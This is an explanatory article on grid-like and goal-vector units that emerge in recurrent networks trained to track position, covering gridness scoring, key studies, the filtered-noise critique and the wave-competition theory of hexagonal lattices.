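# Grid-like and goal-vector units in networks trained to navigate

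## What are grid cells and goal-vector cells, and how is one recognised in a network?

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal passes through any of a set of places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. They lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain that sends its output to the hippocampus. May-Britt and Edvard Moser and their colleagues described them in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005). More than a decade later, researchers began to report units with similar activity maps in artificial neural networks they had trained to track position, and one group built such a network into an agent that finds goals in virtual mazes. Researchers still disagree about how much this similarity reveals about brains, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a grid cell.

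### The cells and what they are for

*Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* (Barry and Burgess, 2014) reviews several other kinds of neuron that carry information about where an animal is. A place cell, in the hippocampus, is mostly silent until the animal's head enters one region of the environment, called the cell's place field. Some place cells have several fields, in no evident order. A head-direction cell fires when the head points within a range of about 100 degrees around the cell's preferred direction. A border cell has a long, thin field that runs parallel to a wall.

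Goal-vector cells, unlike grid cells, fire according to an animal's distance from a goal, the goal's direction, or both. Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues reported such cells in the hippocampus of bats in 2017. For artificial agents, the looser term "goal-vector signal" covers any activity, in one unit or spread over many, from which an observer can read the distance or direction to the goal.

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Gerbils use it in the dark to run straight back to the nest after searching for and finding a missing pup. If an experimenter turns the gerbil before the return leg, too slowly for its vestibular system to register, the gerbil heads off course by the same angle. Errors accumulate during path integration, so animals need landmarks to correct them. After about three circuits of an arena in the dark, hamsters can no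 longer head directly for a nest at its edge.

Neuroscientists suspected from the start that grid cells serve path integration, and the evidence has grown since. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review this evidence in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* and single out an experiment in which removing one type of glutamate receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

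### Four properties to explain

Dorrell and Whittington also reduce twenty years of recordings to four properties that a model of the grid code should explain.

1. Each grid cell fires on a hexagonal lattice of positions. (Hexagonal and triangular are two names for the same lattice, in which every point has six equally distant neighbours.)
2. Each grid cell belongs to a module, a group of cells that share lattice spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Between them, the shifted copies cover the whole space.
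3. One animal has several modules, a handful in a rodent, each with its own lattice.
4. Beside the pure grid cells there are conjunctive cells, which fire only when the animal is at a lattice point and also faces a particular way.

Shifted copies make path integration easy, though the hexagonal pattern gets more attention. Whichever of a grid cell's fields the animal is in, the same partner cell in the module has a field one step north, so the active cell and the animal's step together determine which cell should fire next. They would not if each cell fired at a dozen scattered points, because a different cell could lie to the north of each point. Place cells with a single field each also make the next cell predictable, but they require a separate cell for every position.

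A single module leaves position ambiguous because its pattern repeats, and the third property reduces that ambiguity. In a corridor, a module with a spacing of 30 cm returns to the same state every 30 cm and one with a spacing of 40 cm every 40 cm, but the pair returns to the same combination only every 120 cm. In the brain, the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next, according to Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* that the pattern of correlations across the grid-cell population also stays the same across environments and behavioural states, whatever the animal senses.

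Conjunctive cells move the activity pattern in a continuous attractor network, a circuit that theorists wire by hand. In the model from *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009), the neurons lie on a sheet. Each receives inhibition from a ring of neurons around it, and the whole sheet receives broad excitation. If the inhibition is strong enough, uniform activity becomes unstable and breaks up into bumps on a triangular lattice. The attractor is called continuous because the lattice is equally stable wherever it sits on the sheet. Each neuron also has a preferred direction. It gets extra input when the animal heads that way, and its outgoing connections are shifted a few neurons in that direction. While the animal stands still, the opposing pushes cancel. When it runs, the neurons that prefer its heading push more strongly and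 the pattern slides in proportion to the movement, so any single neuron becomes active at regular intervals in space as bumps pass over it. Given a rat's recorded path, a noiseless sheet of 128 by 128 neurons with its opposite edges joined accumulated less than 15 cm of error over about 260 m and 20 minutes. With variable spiking and a plausible range of network sizes, the distance over which the model could track position accurately fell to somewhere between 10 and 100 m.

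### How researchers train a network to track position

The designer of the attractor model builds in the lattice by choosing the connections, whereas a trained network's designer chooses the task and an algorithm sets the connections.

The usual experiment begins with a simulated rat. A program generates wandering paths through a square arena, typically 2.2 m on a side, and passes the animal's velocity, step by step, to a recurrent network: a network whose units receive their own previous activity as input together with the new signal. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, write down a form that many of these models share:

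h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α [W φ(h(t)) + B u(t) + b]

Here h is the list of the units' internal states, u is the input, W holds the connections among the units, B holds the connections from the input, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The function φ turns an internal state into a firing rate, and α sets how quickly old activity fades. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a more elaborate recurrent network, with learned gates that control what it stores, discards and passes on.

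The readout target is the encoding of position that the network must learn to output. Schaeffer and colleagues list the common choices. The target can be a pair of coordinates, or a distance and an angle, or the activity of a population of simulated place cells, each with a bump of activity at its own spot in the arena. The best-known network in this literature, from Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, had targets of the place-cell kind. At position x, the target activity of simulated place cell i, centred on the point μᵢ, was

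cᵢ = exp(−|x − μᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − μⱼ|² / 2σ²)

so each cell's activity fell off as a Gaussian with distance from its centre, and the activities of all the cells summed to one. A second set of targets encoded head direction in a similar way.

Training uses backpropagation through time. The program runs the network along a stretch of path (100 steps for Banino and colleagues), measures the mismatch between output and target at every step, works backwards through the steps to find how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce it. Many designers add dropout, which silences a random share of units (half for Banino and colleagues) at each step of training so that the network cannot rely on a small set of them.

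Banino and colleagues used a network with an LSTM of 128 units, then a layer of 512 units with dropout, then the output. They looked for lattices in the 512-unit layer. The readout target applies only to the output, so it does not directly specify what the units in that layer should do.

### Scoring a unit

Researchers decide whether a unit is grid-like using a procedure borrowed from the analysis of recorded neurons. Details vary between laboratories, but the steps are much the same in the animal study *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* and in Wang and colleagues' network paper.

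1. Make an activity map. Run the trained network along paths that cover the arena, divide the floor into bins (32 by 32 for Banino and colleagues), and average the unit's activity in each bin.
2. Compute the spatial autocorrelogram. Slide a copy of the map over the original and, at each displacement, take the correlation across the bins where the two overlap. The result is a second map, this time of displacements. For a hexagonal lattice it has a peak at the centre, where the copy lies exactly on the original, and six peaks around it.
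3. Cut out a ring. Remove the central peak, which every map produces, and the outer margin. The six surrounding peaks remain.
4. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated version with the unrotated one.
5. Take the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees, and subtract the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150.

In symbols, with ρ for the correlation after a given rotation:

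gridness = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

In an invented example, a unit's ring has correlations of 0.68 at 60 degrees and 0.61 at 120, and −0.22, −0.17 and −0.12 at 30, 90 and 150. The score is the lower of the first two minus the highest of the other three, or 0.61 − (−0.12) = 0.73. A square lattice matches itself at 90 degrees, so it might have a correlation of 0.70 there and −0.15 at the other angles, for a score of −0.15 − 0.70 = −0.85.

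Whether a score of 0.73 is high depends on what chance would produce, which is usually estimated by shuffling the data. In *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice*, the experimenters shifted each cell's activity along the animal's path by a random interval, which breaks the link between firing and place, and recomputed the score, repeating this 1,000 times per cell. In another mouse study, *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, the threshold was the 95th percentile of 115,000 pooled shuffled scores, which was 0.47. Banino and colleagues instead kept the local shape of each firing field and scattered the fields at random over the map. They also used the 95th percentile, but calculated it separately for each unit, and the average over units was 0.37.

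Other network papers use different thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues, in a sweep of more than 11,000 networks, used 0.8, though they counted a network as having possible grid cells if even one unit passed. Wang and colleagues use 0.3. The invented unit above is therefore grid-like by the standard of Banino and colleagues, and by that of Wang and colleagues if it meets their further conditions, but not by that of Schaeffer and colleagues. A score of 0.73 also doesn't mean quite the same thing in different laboratories, because they use different rings to calculate it. The calcium-imaging study tries a series of rings for each cell and keeps the best result, which can only raise scores.

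The number of units counted as grid-like can depend heavily on the threshold. Wang and colleagues counted 58 among 2,048 at a threshold of 0.3, and 542 when they relaxed it to 0.1. They argue that many of the additional units have fields that are triangular locally but bend near the walls, so the score understates how grid-like they are. That may well be right, but a percentage of "grid cells" in a network means very little unless the threshold is given. For comparison, the rat recordings that passed a strict selection in *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* had a mean score of 1.26, and only one in twenty scored below 0.68.

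A unit can also score high without being a grid cell. Schaeffer and colleagues found high-scoring units whose activity formed a triangle with no repeating pattern. Three blobs at the corners of an equilateral triangle have six displacements between them, which form a hexagon in the autocorrelogram. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat a count based on the score as an upper bound on the number of grid cells. Wang and colleagues guard against the problem by requiring at least four separate fields. Smoothed random noise can also produce hexagon-like maps, which became an early objection to the network results.

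Shuffling does not fully solve this. The usual procedure destroys all relation between firing and place, so it can test whether a cell has spatial tuning but not whether that tuning has a particular pattern, as *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* explains. A unit with a few irregular firing fields might score well above the shuffled data. The field-scattering shuffle of Banino and colleagues is a better control because the scattered maps still contain fields.

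The deeper limitation is that the score is computed for one unit at a time. It bears on only the first of the four properties, so a network could be full of high-scoring units and have no modules. Some newer tools also take the population into account. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for research on continuous attractor networks, picks its threshold by searching over sets of top-scoring cells and checking, among other things, how well each set as a whole encodes position. It also measures how tightly each cell's firing concentrates in a state space decoded from the whole population. This measure agreed in direction with the grid score in all 20 modules of recorded entorhinal cells, but the correlation averaged only about 0.5 in magnitude.

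Goal-vector signals have no equivalent of the gridness score, so researchers use decoding instead. Banino and colleagues recorded the units of their agent's controlling network over 200 episodes, fitted a linear regression to predict the distance and compass direction to the goal from the units' activity, and tested it on held-out data. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and true values. A high correlation shows that the information is present in the population, but it does not show that any single unit behaves like the bat's goal-vector cells or that the agent uses the information to steer.

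## What did the first networks trained to track position show?

The first of these networks tracked position very well, and no one reported a grid-like unit in it. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016), Kanitscheider and Fiete gave their network a harder problem than path integration alone. A simulated rat wandered through random ten-sided enclosures with noisy readings of its own speed and heading and no view of its surroundings. When it touched a wall, it also received noisy readings of its distance from the wall and its angle to it. Many points along the boundary could produce the same readings, so one contact was rarely enough to locate the rat.

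Their network had 256 LSTM units and was trained to output a pair of coordinates. They trained it on three versions of the task. In the easiest, the enclosure never changed, but the rat started each trial at an unknown point. In the second, every trial took place in a new enclosure. In the third, each trial used one of 100 familiar enclosures, and the network had to identify the enclosure as well as the rat's position.

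Kanitscheider and Fiete compared the network with a particle filter, a standard algorithm in robotics. A particle filter keeps a large set of guesses about position, moves each one according to the measured motion, and drops those that fit the wall contacts badly. In the familiar enclosure, the network matched a filter that had 1,000 guesses and the exact coordinates of the walls. In new enclosures, its error was about 50% higher than that of a filter supplied with the geometry. With 100 enclosures to choose from, it did about as well as a filter with 10,000 guesses. It also did much better than an algorithm that keeps a single running estimate and corrects it at the walls, which Kanitscheider and Fiete offer as an abstraction of the attractor models. The network's units also carried information about uncertainty. In the single-enclosure task, a linear regression on their activity could predict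 how widely the particle filter's guesses were spread, and in which direction.

The units resembled hippocampal place cells. They had stable firing fields and little or no preference for a heading, and their fields changed from one enclosure to another, which neuroscientists call remapping. In the network trained on new enclosures, the fields were stable and remapped even in enclosures not used in training, with every connection fixed.

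Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, point out that the 2016 paper reports no grid-like patterns. This doesn't establish that there were none, but it does suggest that a network can learn to track position very well without an obvious lattice code, and therefore that something besides the task must explain the lattices other groups found.

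### Cueva and Wei: lattices that follow the walls

As far as they knew, Cueva and Wei were the first to obtain lattice-like maps by training a recurrent network to navigate. Their simple network had 100 units, received a simulated animal's speed and heading, and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Each unit's activity was the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of its internal state, so it could range from −1 to 1, whereas a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. The animal started in the middle of a square, triangular or hexagonal arena and moved for 500 time steps.

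Cueva and Wei also put the network under pressures that the task itself did not impose. They added random noise to every unit, and they set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90% of it, in their example), so that the network had to hold on to a position while the noise disturbed it. They also penalised activity. To the error in position they added a "metabolic cost",

R = (1 / NTM) Σ uᵢ(t, m)²

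which is the squared activity u averaged over all N units, T time steps and M trials. A further term penalised large input and output connections.

Only networks trained with both noise and a metabolic cost developed units with several roundish firing fields arranged in a regular lattice. Other units in these networks fired in stripes that usually ran parallel to one of the walls, and many were active along part of the boundary, as border cells are. Most of the rest had stable but irregular fields. Many units also responded in proportion to running speed, and those most strongly tuned to heading tended to have no clear spatial pattern.

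The lattices were close to triangular in the triangular and hexagonal arenas but rectangular in the square arena. This is a serious mismatch with rats, whose grid cells usually form triangular lattices in square boxes too. Cueva and Wei identified their cell types by examining the activity maps, and they call all of these lattices grid-like, although the rectangular ones would fail the gridness test.

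They replied that laboratory rats have generally been in environments of other shapes, whereas the network had only been in one. They proposed raising rats in a single square enclosure to see whether square lattices appear. The prediction is fair, but until someone confirms it, the simpler reading is that the network's lattices follow the walls much more closely than the brain's do.

The walls also helped the network correct its estimate of position. Whenever the simulated animal's next heading would have taken it through a wall, the program drew a new one. This change in the pattern of headings was the network's only cue that a wall was there, and the network learned to use it. The squared error in position grew at a roughly constant rate between encounters with the walls and dropped after an encounter. As a result, the error stayed stable on runs at least 10,000 times longer than the 500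 steps used in training. The network was therefore doing path integration with correction at the walls, and its border-like units may well have been part of the correction.

Cueva and Wei also followed the units through training. Early on, all the maps resembled those of border cells. Some units kept such maps to the end, while those that finished with a lattice changed a great deal. In rats, border cells are present about two weeks after birth, and grid cells mature at about four weeks. The order is the same in the network and in rats, but this is weak evidence because Cueva and Wei describe their learning rule as biologically implausible, and coarse maps might precede fine ones under many learning rules.

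The network differed from the brain in other ways, most of which Cueva and Wei acknowledge. Its lattices repeated only a few times across the arena, and all had much the same spacing, whereas a rodent's grid cells form several modules with different spacings. The connections among the units also did not seem to resemble those in the hand-wired attractor models.

### Banino and colleagues: a quarter of the units

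The network that Banino and colleagues published the same year seemed to provide two of these missing results, hexagonal patterns in a square arena and more than one spacing. It was trained to predict the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 head-direction cells. The place cells' firing fields were extremely narrow, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide. At the start of each path, the program set the LSTM's state from the true activity of the target cells, so the network started with a known position and only had to update it.

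After 15 seconds of movement, the position decoded from the trained network's output was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. Always guessing the centre of the arena would give an average error of about 84 cm if the animal covered the floor evenly.

Of the 512 units in the linear layer between the LSTM and the output, 129 (25.2%) passed the test for hexagonal regularity. About 26 would be expected to pass by chance at the 95th-percentile threshold, if the shuffled maps estimate chance accurately. Another 10.2% of the layer resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% resembled border cells. Fourteen of the grid-like units were also tuned to heading, as conjunctive cells are.

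Grid-like units appeared consistently when Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times from different random starting points. On average, 23% of the units were grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. When they trained the network without dropout, the regular patterns disappeared. They regard dropout as a parallel to noise in the nervous system, and they cite Kanitscheider and Fiete's network as another case where grids failed to appear without such regularisation. That comparison is loose, because the 2016 network also had a different target, different inputs and enclosures of many shapes. Banino and colleagues' own comparison with and without dropout is a much cleaner test. Together with the noise and activity penalty that Cueva and Wei used, it indicates that the emergence of grid-like units depends on the constraints on a network as well as its task.

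The spacings of the grid-like units ranged from 28 to 115 cm and fell into three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each centre is about 1.5 times the one before, which is within the range found in rodents. The clusters look like grid modules, but the analysis used only spacings, not orientations or shifts, and a pattern with a spacing of 106 cm repeats only about twice across a 2.2 m arena. In a circular arena, Banino and colleagues found two clusters, at 58 and 96 cm.

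These units are in a linear layer after the LSTM, which limits what they can do. Each unit only adds up the LSTM's 128 outputs using its own weights, so the 512 activity maps are different mixtures of the same 128 maps. Unlike the grid cells of the attractor models, the units have no connections to one another and no memory of their own. The LSTM stores and updates the position, and the grid-like units pass it on to the output.

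### The filtered-noise objection

In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues raised early doubts about the hexagons in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. They trained an LSTM network of the same design, and also tried the very narrow place-cell targets that Banino and colleagues had used, but got irregular, partly repeating patterns that only occasionally looked hexagonal.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later quantified their objection in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They compared the 25 most grid-like units from the published maps with the 25 most grid-like cells from each of two sets of brain recordings. The recorded cells had visibly regular lattices, but the network's units did not. The units scored no higher for gridness than maps of low-pass-filtered noise.

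One can make such noise by filling every bin of a map with a random number, then blurring the map until only gradual variation is left. The random highs and lows merge into smooth blobs, whose typical size depends on the amount of blurring.

A map like this can get a good score without having a lattice. Neighbouring blobs of similar size tend to lie at similar distances from one another, and a flat surface has room for about six around each, as with coins on a table. The symmetry of the autocorrelogram also makes a good score more likely. Sliding the copy 40 cm east produces the same comparison as sliding it 40 cm west, so every peak has a twin on the opposite side. The ring therefore looks hexagonal if just three pairs of peaks happen to fall at roughly even angles.

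Such chance alignments are common in a small arena, because each unit has too few firing fields for them to average out. In the version of the network that Banino and colleagues built into their navigating agent, the grid-like units had 3 to 13 firing fields each. In a far larger arena, the noise would produce a nearly uniform ring with a score close to zero, whereas a true lattice would keep its six peaks.

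The scoring procedure adds to the effect. Banino and colleagues kept each unit's best score from a series of rings, so an irregular map had several chances to score highly. They scored the shuffled maps the same way, so this alone cannot explain why so many units outscored the shuffled maps.

The shuffle itself is the likelier explanation, because it leaves scattered fields crowded together in some places and far apart in others. Blobs in filtered noise are more evenly spaced, because two separate peaks must have a dip between them. Filtered noise is therefore probably a stricter control, and a quarter of the units could score above the scattered fields without scoring above the noise. Banino and colleagues also compared the units' scores with those from 500 untrained networks, but this second control was easier to pass than the shuffle.

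The units' maps were stable late in training and the network's output tracked position accurately, so the units' activity was not random. The objection is to the word "grid", because some smooth, patchy maps would be expected to look hexagonal even if nothing in the training favoured hexagons. Counts from the agent's version of the network fit this reading. About a fifth of its 256 units were classed as grid-like, but another 174 had a similar number of fields and were not. The grid-like units may be the most regular members of a large irregular population, though the counts alone cannot prove it.

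The clustered spacings are weaker evidence than they first appear, for a related reason. In their 2019 simulations, Sorscher and colleagues also found spacings that clustered at ratios of about 1.4, and traced the clustering to their square arena, in which only certain wavelengths fit. This explanation may not apply exactly to the results of Banino and colleagues, because their arena had walls and Sorscher's had joined edges.

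Sorscher and colleagues reported a separate problem in 2023. When they removed a wall of the training arena and let the simulated animal walk past the boundary, the activity of the network's units usually froze at the values it had reached there, whereas grid cells in animals keep firing in new places. The network had learned to add up movements only inside the arena. They also got similar accuracy and similar patterns from a much simpler recurrent network, so neither result required the elaborate design. They did obtain regular hexagonal lattices when they used other constraints.

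In their January 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington have reservations about both 2018 results. They credit Cueva and Wei with finding grid and band-like units but note that the grids were often square. They describe the units of Banino and colleagues as "somewhat griddy" and repeat the concern about filtered noise. They still conclude that networks trained to track position can learn grid cells, but they base this mainly on later models.

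## Why can training produce a hexagonal pattern?

Sorscher and colleagues explained mathematically why their networks produced regular lattices. When a network learns to reproduce a population of simulated place cells, some spatial frequencies grow faster than others in its units' activity maps, until each map consists mostly of waves of a single wavelength. These waves can run in any direction and add up to stripes, squares, hexagons or irregular patches. If activity cannot fall below zero, training favors three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

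### Hexagons in a network that does not track position

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, had already produced hexagons without path integration. In their model, a single output cell receives connections from 625 simulated place cells while a virtual animal wanders around a square arena whose opposite edges are joined. They ran the connections in this direction because grid cells disappear when experimenters inactivate place cells, and because young animals seem to have place cells before grid cells.

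The connections change according to Oja's rule:

ΔJᵢ = ε (ψ rᵢ − ψ² Jᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the activity of place cell i, Jᵢ is the strength of its connection to the output cell, ψ is the activity of the output cell, and ε is the learning rate. The first term strengthens a connection when the place cell and the output cell are active together, and the second stops the connections from growing without limit. The connections settle on the first principal component of the input, which is the weighted sum of place cell activities that varies most as the animal moves. Principal component analysis is the standard statistical method for finding such sums.

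With no further constraint, the output cell developed a square lattice. Most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, so Dordek and colleagues then reset any negative connection to zero. The lattice became hexagonal. Over about 1,500 simulations, the mean gridness score was 1.07 with this constraint and 0.30 without it. They averaged the correlations at each set of angles instead of taking the extremes, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Banino and colleagues. The constrained network developed hexagons even when it started from stripes or squares.

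A hexagonal pattern required input that averaged zero as well as nonnegative connections. Dordek and colleagues got no hexagons from plain Gaussian place cells, whose activity does not average zero, but any one of three changes produced them: giving each place cell an inhibitory surround, using the change in its activity from one moment to the next, or subtracting a running average from the output.

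### Learning as a competition between waves

In networks trained to track position, the place cells are targets and not inputs, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Sorscher and colleagues began in 2019 with the last step of the task, in which the network has to turn the activity of its hidden units into place-cell activity through one layer of connections. They wrote the error as

E = ‖P − GW‖²

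Each row of P holds the target activity of every simulated place cell at one position in the arena. The corresponding row of G holds the activity of the hidden units at that position, and W holds the readout connections.

Take a single hidden unit, and let g be its activity map, with its overall size held fixed. The best readout connections for any given map follow from ordinary least squares. Once they are in place, reducing the error is the same as increasing gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ is the spatial correlation matrix of the targets. The entry of Σ for two positions is high when the target population is in a similar state at both, and negative when the two states are opposed. If learning climbs the gradient of this quantity, the map changes according to

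dg/dt = Σg − λg

where λ keeps the map from growing overall. Activity at one position therefore encourages activity wherever the target code is similar, and discourages it wherever the code is opposed.

This equation becomes simple if the target cells cover the arena evenly, because Σ then depends only on the displacement between two positions. Multiplying a plane wave (a pattern of smooth parallel stripes) by such a matrix changes the height of the wave but not its shape. Each wave then grows independently of the others, at a rate set by

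λ(k) = |p̂(k)|²

Here k is the wave's spatial frequency in radians per metre, so the wavelength is 2π/k. The function p̂ is the Fourier transform of one target cell's tuning curve, which measures how much of each frequency the curve contains. Growth is exponential, so the frequency with the most power in the targets soon dominates the map. Dorrell and Whittington compare the effect to a band-pass filter, which lets one band of frequencies through and suppresses the rest.

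### Three targets compared

The shape of the target therefore decides which frequency wins. A centre-surround target has the tuning curve

p(x) = a exp(−|x|² / 2σ₁²) − b exp(−|x|² / 2σ₂²)

and in two dimensions its transform is proportional to

a σ₁² exp(−σ₁²k² / 2) − b σ₂² exp(−σ₂²k² / 2)

The widths are squared because the volume of a bump on a flat surface is proportional to its height times the square of its width. Suppose the centre has a width of 0.12 m and the surround a width of 0.24 m. At equal height, the surround has four times the volume of the centre. The table gives the power of three targets at four frequencies, as a percentage of each target's maximum.

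| Target | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 11.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian, 0.12 m | 100 | 79 | 40 | 16 |
| Centre four times as high as surround | 0 | 30 | 100 | 62 |
| Centre and surround equally high | 100 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

A plain Gaussian has the most power at frequency zero, which corresponds to uniform activity. Among waves with nonzero frequency, the longest have the most power, so the target doesn't set a lattice spacing. A lattice can still appear, but the arena determines it. When Sorscher and colleagues trained networks on broad Gaussian targets in 2019, they got square lattices made of the longest waves that fit between the walls. They suggest this also explains the square lattices that Cueva and Wei found, although that network had to output coordinates rather than place-cell activity.

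If the centre is four times as high as the surround, the two volumes cancel and the power at frequency zero vanishes. The maximum then lies where

k² = 2 ln(σ₂² / σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²) = 2 ln 4 / (0.0576 − 0.0144) ≈ 64.2

so k is about 8.0 per metre and the wavelength about 0.78 m. In a hexagonal lattice, rows of fields lie one wavelength apart and neighbouring fields are 2/√3 times as far apart as the rows, so the lattice spacing is about 0.91 m.

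Simulations agree well with this part of the theory. For a surround twice as wide as the centre, the same formula gives a spacing of 7.55 times the centre width. In simulations across many place-cell widths, Dordek and colleagues found that spacing increased linearly with width, with a slope of about 7.5.

When the centre and surround are equally high, the power is again greatest at zero frequency. The two terms cancel exactly at 8.0 per metre, and a weak secondary peak remains at 11.3 per metre, with about 1% of the maximum power. Such a cell would be an odd target because it would be silent at its own centre and inhibited around it. Subtracting one Gaussian from another is therefore not enough to favour a lattice. The balance between them also matters, though it need not be perfect. For these widths, a nonzero frequency has the most power at any height ratio between about 2.8 and 16, but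 the favoured spacing changes with the ratio.

Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 networks used a difference of softmaxes, in which the activities in each Gaussian population sum to one before one population is subtracted from the other. This automatically balances centre and surround, much as the height ratio of four does here.

### Why three waves at 60 degrees

So far the theory explains the spacing but not the hexagons. The target cells' tuning curves are circular, so waves of the favoured frequency grow equally fast in every direction. If each wave is plotted as a point, with its frequency as the distance from the origin and its direction as the angle, these waves form a ring. One wave from the ring gives stripes, two at right angles give a square lattice, and three at 60 degrees can give a hexagonal one. A random mixture of many waves gives irregular patches of roughly even size, like filtered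 noise. All these patterns reproduce the targets equally well.

Penalising negative activity favours hexagonal patterns over others that would otherwise do equally well. Sorscher and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind and expanded it in powers of the activity, g. The constant, linear and squared terms favour none of the patterns. The cubic term depends on the average, over the arena, of the product of three waves. This average is zero unless the three wavevectors, the arrows that give each wave's frequency and direction, add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length can do this only if they form an equilateral triangle when laid end to end. Waves in those directions have stripes at 60 degrees to one another. The penalty also favours positioning the three waves so that their crests coincide, which produces the isolated peaks of a hexagonal lattice.

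The hexagonal pattern has an advantage because its peaks are higher than its troughs are deep. It is the sum of three waves, and if each has height 1, the sum reaches 3 where their crests coincide but never falls below −1.5. A single wave, which makes stripes, has troughs as deep as its peaks are high, and so does the sum of two waves at right angles, which makes squares. Cutting off everything below zero therefore removes half of the power (the average of the squared activity) from stripes and squares, but only about 36% from the hexagonal pattern.

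Dordek and colleagues reached the same ranking by a different method. They proved that, for a very large arena and a single favoured frequency, a nonnegative striped or square pattern can have at most half of its power at that frequency. They also reported a hexagonal pattern with 51%, but did not claim that it was the best possible. Setting the negative part of the three-wave sum to zero gives about 64% on the same measure, so the advantage of hexagons is considerably larger than their comparison suggests.

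Nonnegativity is one of a broad class of constraints that, according to the theory, should favour hexagons. These constraints treat an increase in activity differently from an equal decrease. The hyperbolic tangent, which many recurrent networks use, treats the two alike, so it does not favour hexagons over other patterns.

With a nonnegativity constraint and a further constraint on total activity, the learning equation is almost identical to the equation for activity in a hand-wired attractor model, such as Burak and Fiete's sheet of neurons. The correlation matrix Σ takes the place of the connections between neurons. Sorscher and colleagues proved that the two equations settle into the same patterns, though one pattern forms across the arena during training and the other forms across the sheet while the circuit runs. This may explain why hand-wired attractor models whose firing rates could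 not go negative also produced hexagons.

### What happened in trained networks

In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues tested the predictions on a simple recurrent network, a one-layer network like Dordek and colleagues', and an LSTM network modelled on Banino and colleagues'. All three learned square lattices from broad Gaussian targets and irregular, partly repeating patterns from centre-surround targets. They learned regular hexagonal patterns from centre-surround targets when their activity (or, in the one-layer network, the connections) also had to be nonnegative.

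For a closer comparison in the 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 4,096 units to output the activity of 512 simulated place cells in a 2.2 m arena. One version used tanh units, whose activity can be negative, and the other used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. The researchers also varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large connection weights among the units.

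The ReLU networks had much higher average gridness scores at every strength of weight decay. Many of their units had regular hexagonal maps, as grid cells do. A softer penalty on negative activity had the same effect, which supports the view that the sign of the activity matters, rather than some other property of ReLUs. Networks with either kind of unit could track position accurately inside the arena if the weight decay was not too strong. A network can therefore solve the task without regular hexagons, and the constraint on activity determines whether it develops them.

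A small weight decay penalty on the recurrent connections let the networks keep tracking position well beyond the walls of the training arena, where the network of Banino and colleagues had failed.

Some units in the 2023 networks had irregular maps that the theory did not predict. These maps developed late in training, after a large population of hexagonal units had formed. Researchers dispute how reliably other networks follow the theory. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the lattices are fragile, but *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, challenged their analysis.

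### Where the explanation runs out

The theory treats training as a static problem of finding the set of activity maps that best reproduces the targets, as if learning could adjust the maps directly. A real recurrent network has to generate its maps from a stream of velocities, and training changes only its connections. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their theory did not explain how a trained network holds its activity pattern steady or moves it as the animal moves.

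In *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026) bring path integration into the theory by treating it as the combination of a sequence of movements. They found that hidden units abruptly specialise in single frequencies and form groups, with the units in each group spread evenly across the possible shifts. For movements on a flat surface, a single frequency is one plane wave, so a hexagonal map still requires combining several plane waves.

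The derivation also treats nonnegativity only approximately, because it assumes a weak, smooth penalty, whereas a ReLU cuts off negative activity completely. *Hippocampal Spike-Timing Correlations Lead to Hexagonal Grid Fields* (2017) describes a related model in which connections from place cells learn hexagonal patterns. The linear part of that theory also predicts the spacing well, but a hard positivity constraint makes it difficult to calculate where hexagons change to stripes. The case for hexagons under a hard constraint therefore relies more on simulations, and on comparisons like that of Dordek and colleagues, than on the cubic term.

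The arena also limits which waves are possible. In a square arena with joined edges, each wave must repeat a whole number of times along each side. If the sides are 2.2 m long, the frequency along each wall must be a multiple of about 2.86 per metre. For the balanced target in the example, the available waves closest to 8.0 per metre run along the two diagonals, at 8.1. They are at right angles, so without nonnegativity the best map would be a square lattice turned by 45 degrees. One diagonal wave and two waves at 9.0 per metre come closest to forming an equilateral triangle. The two waves at 9.0 have about 95% of the maximum power, so a slightly distorted hexagonal lattice loses little power. A smaller arena would allow fewer waves and could distort the lattice more.

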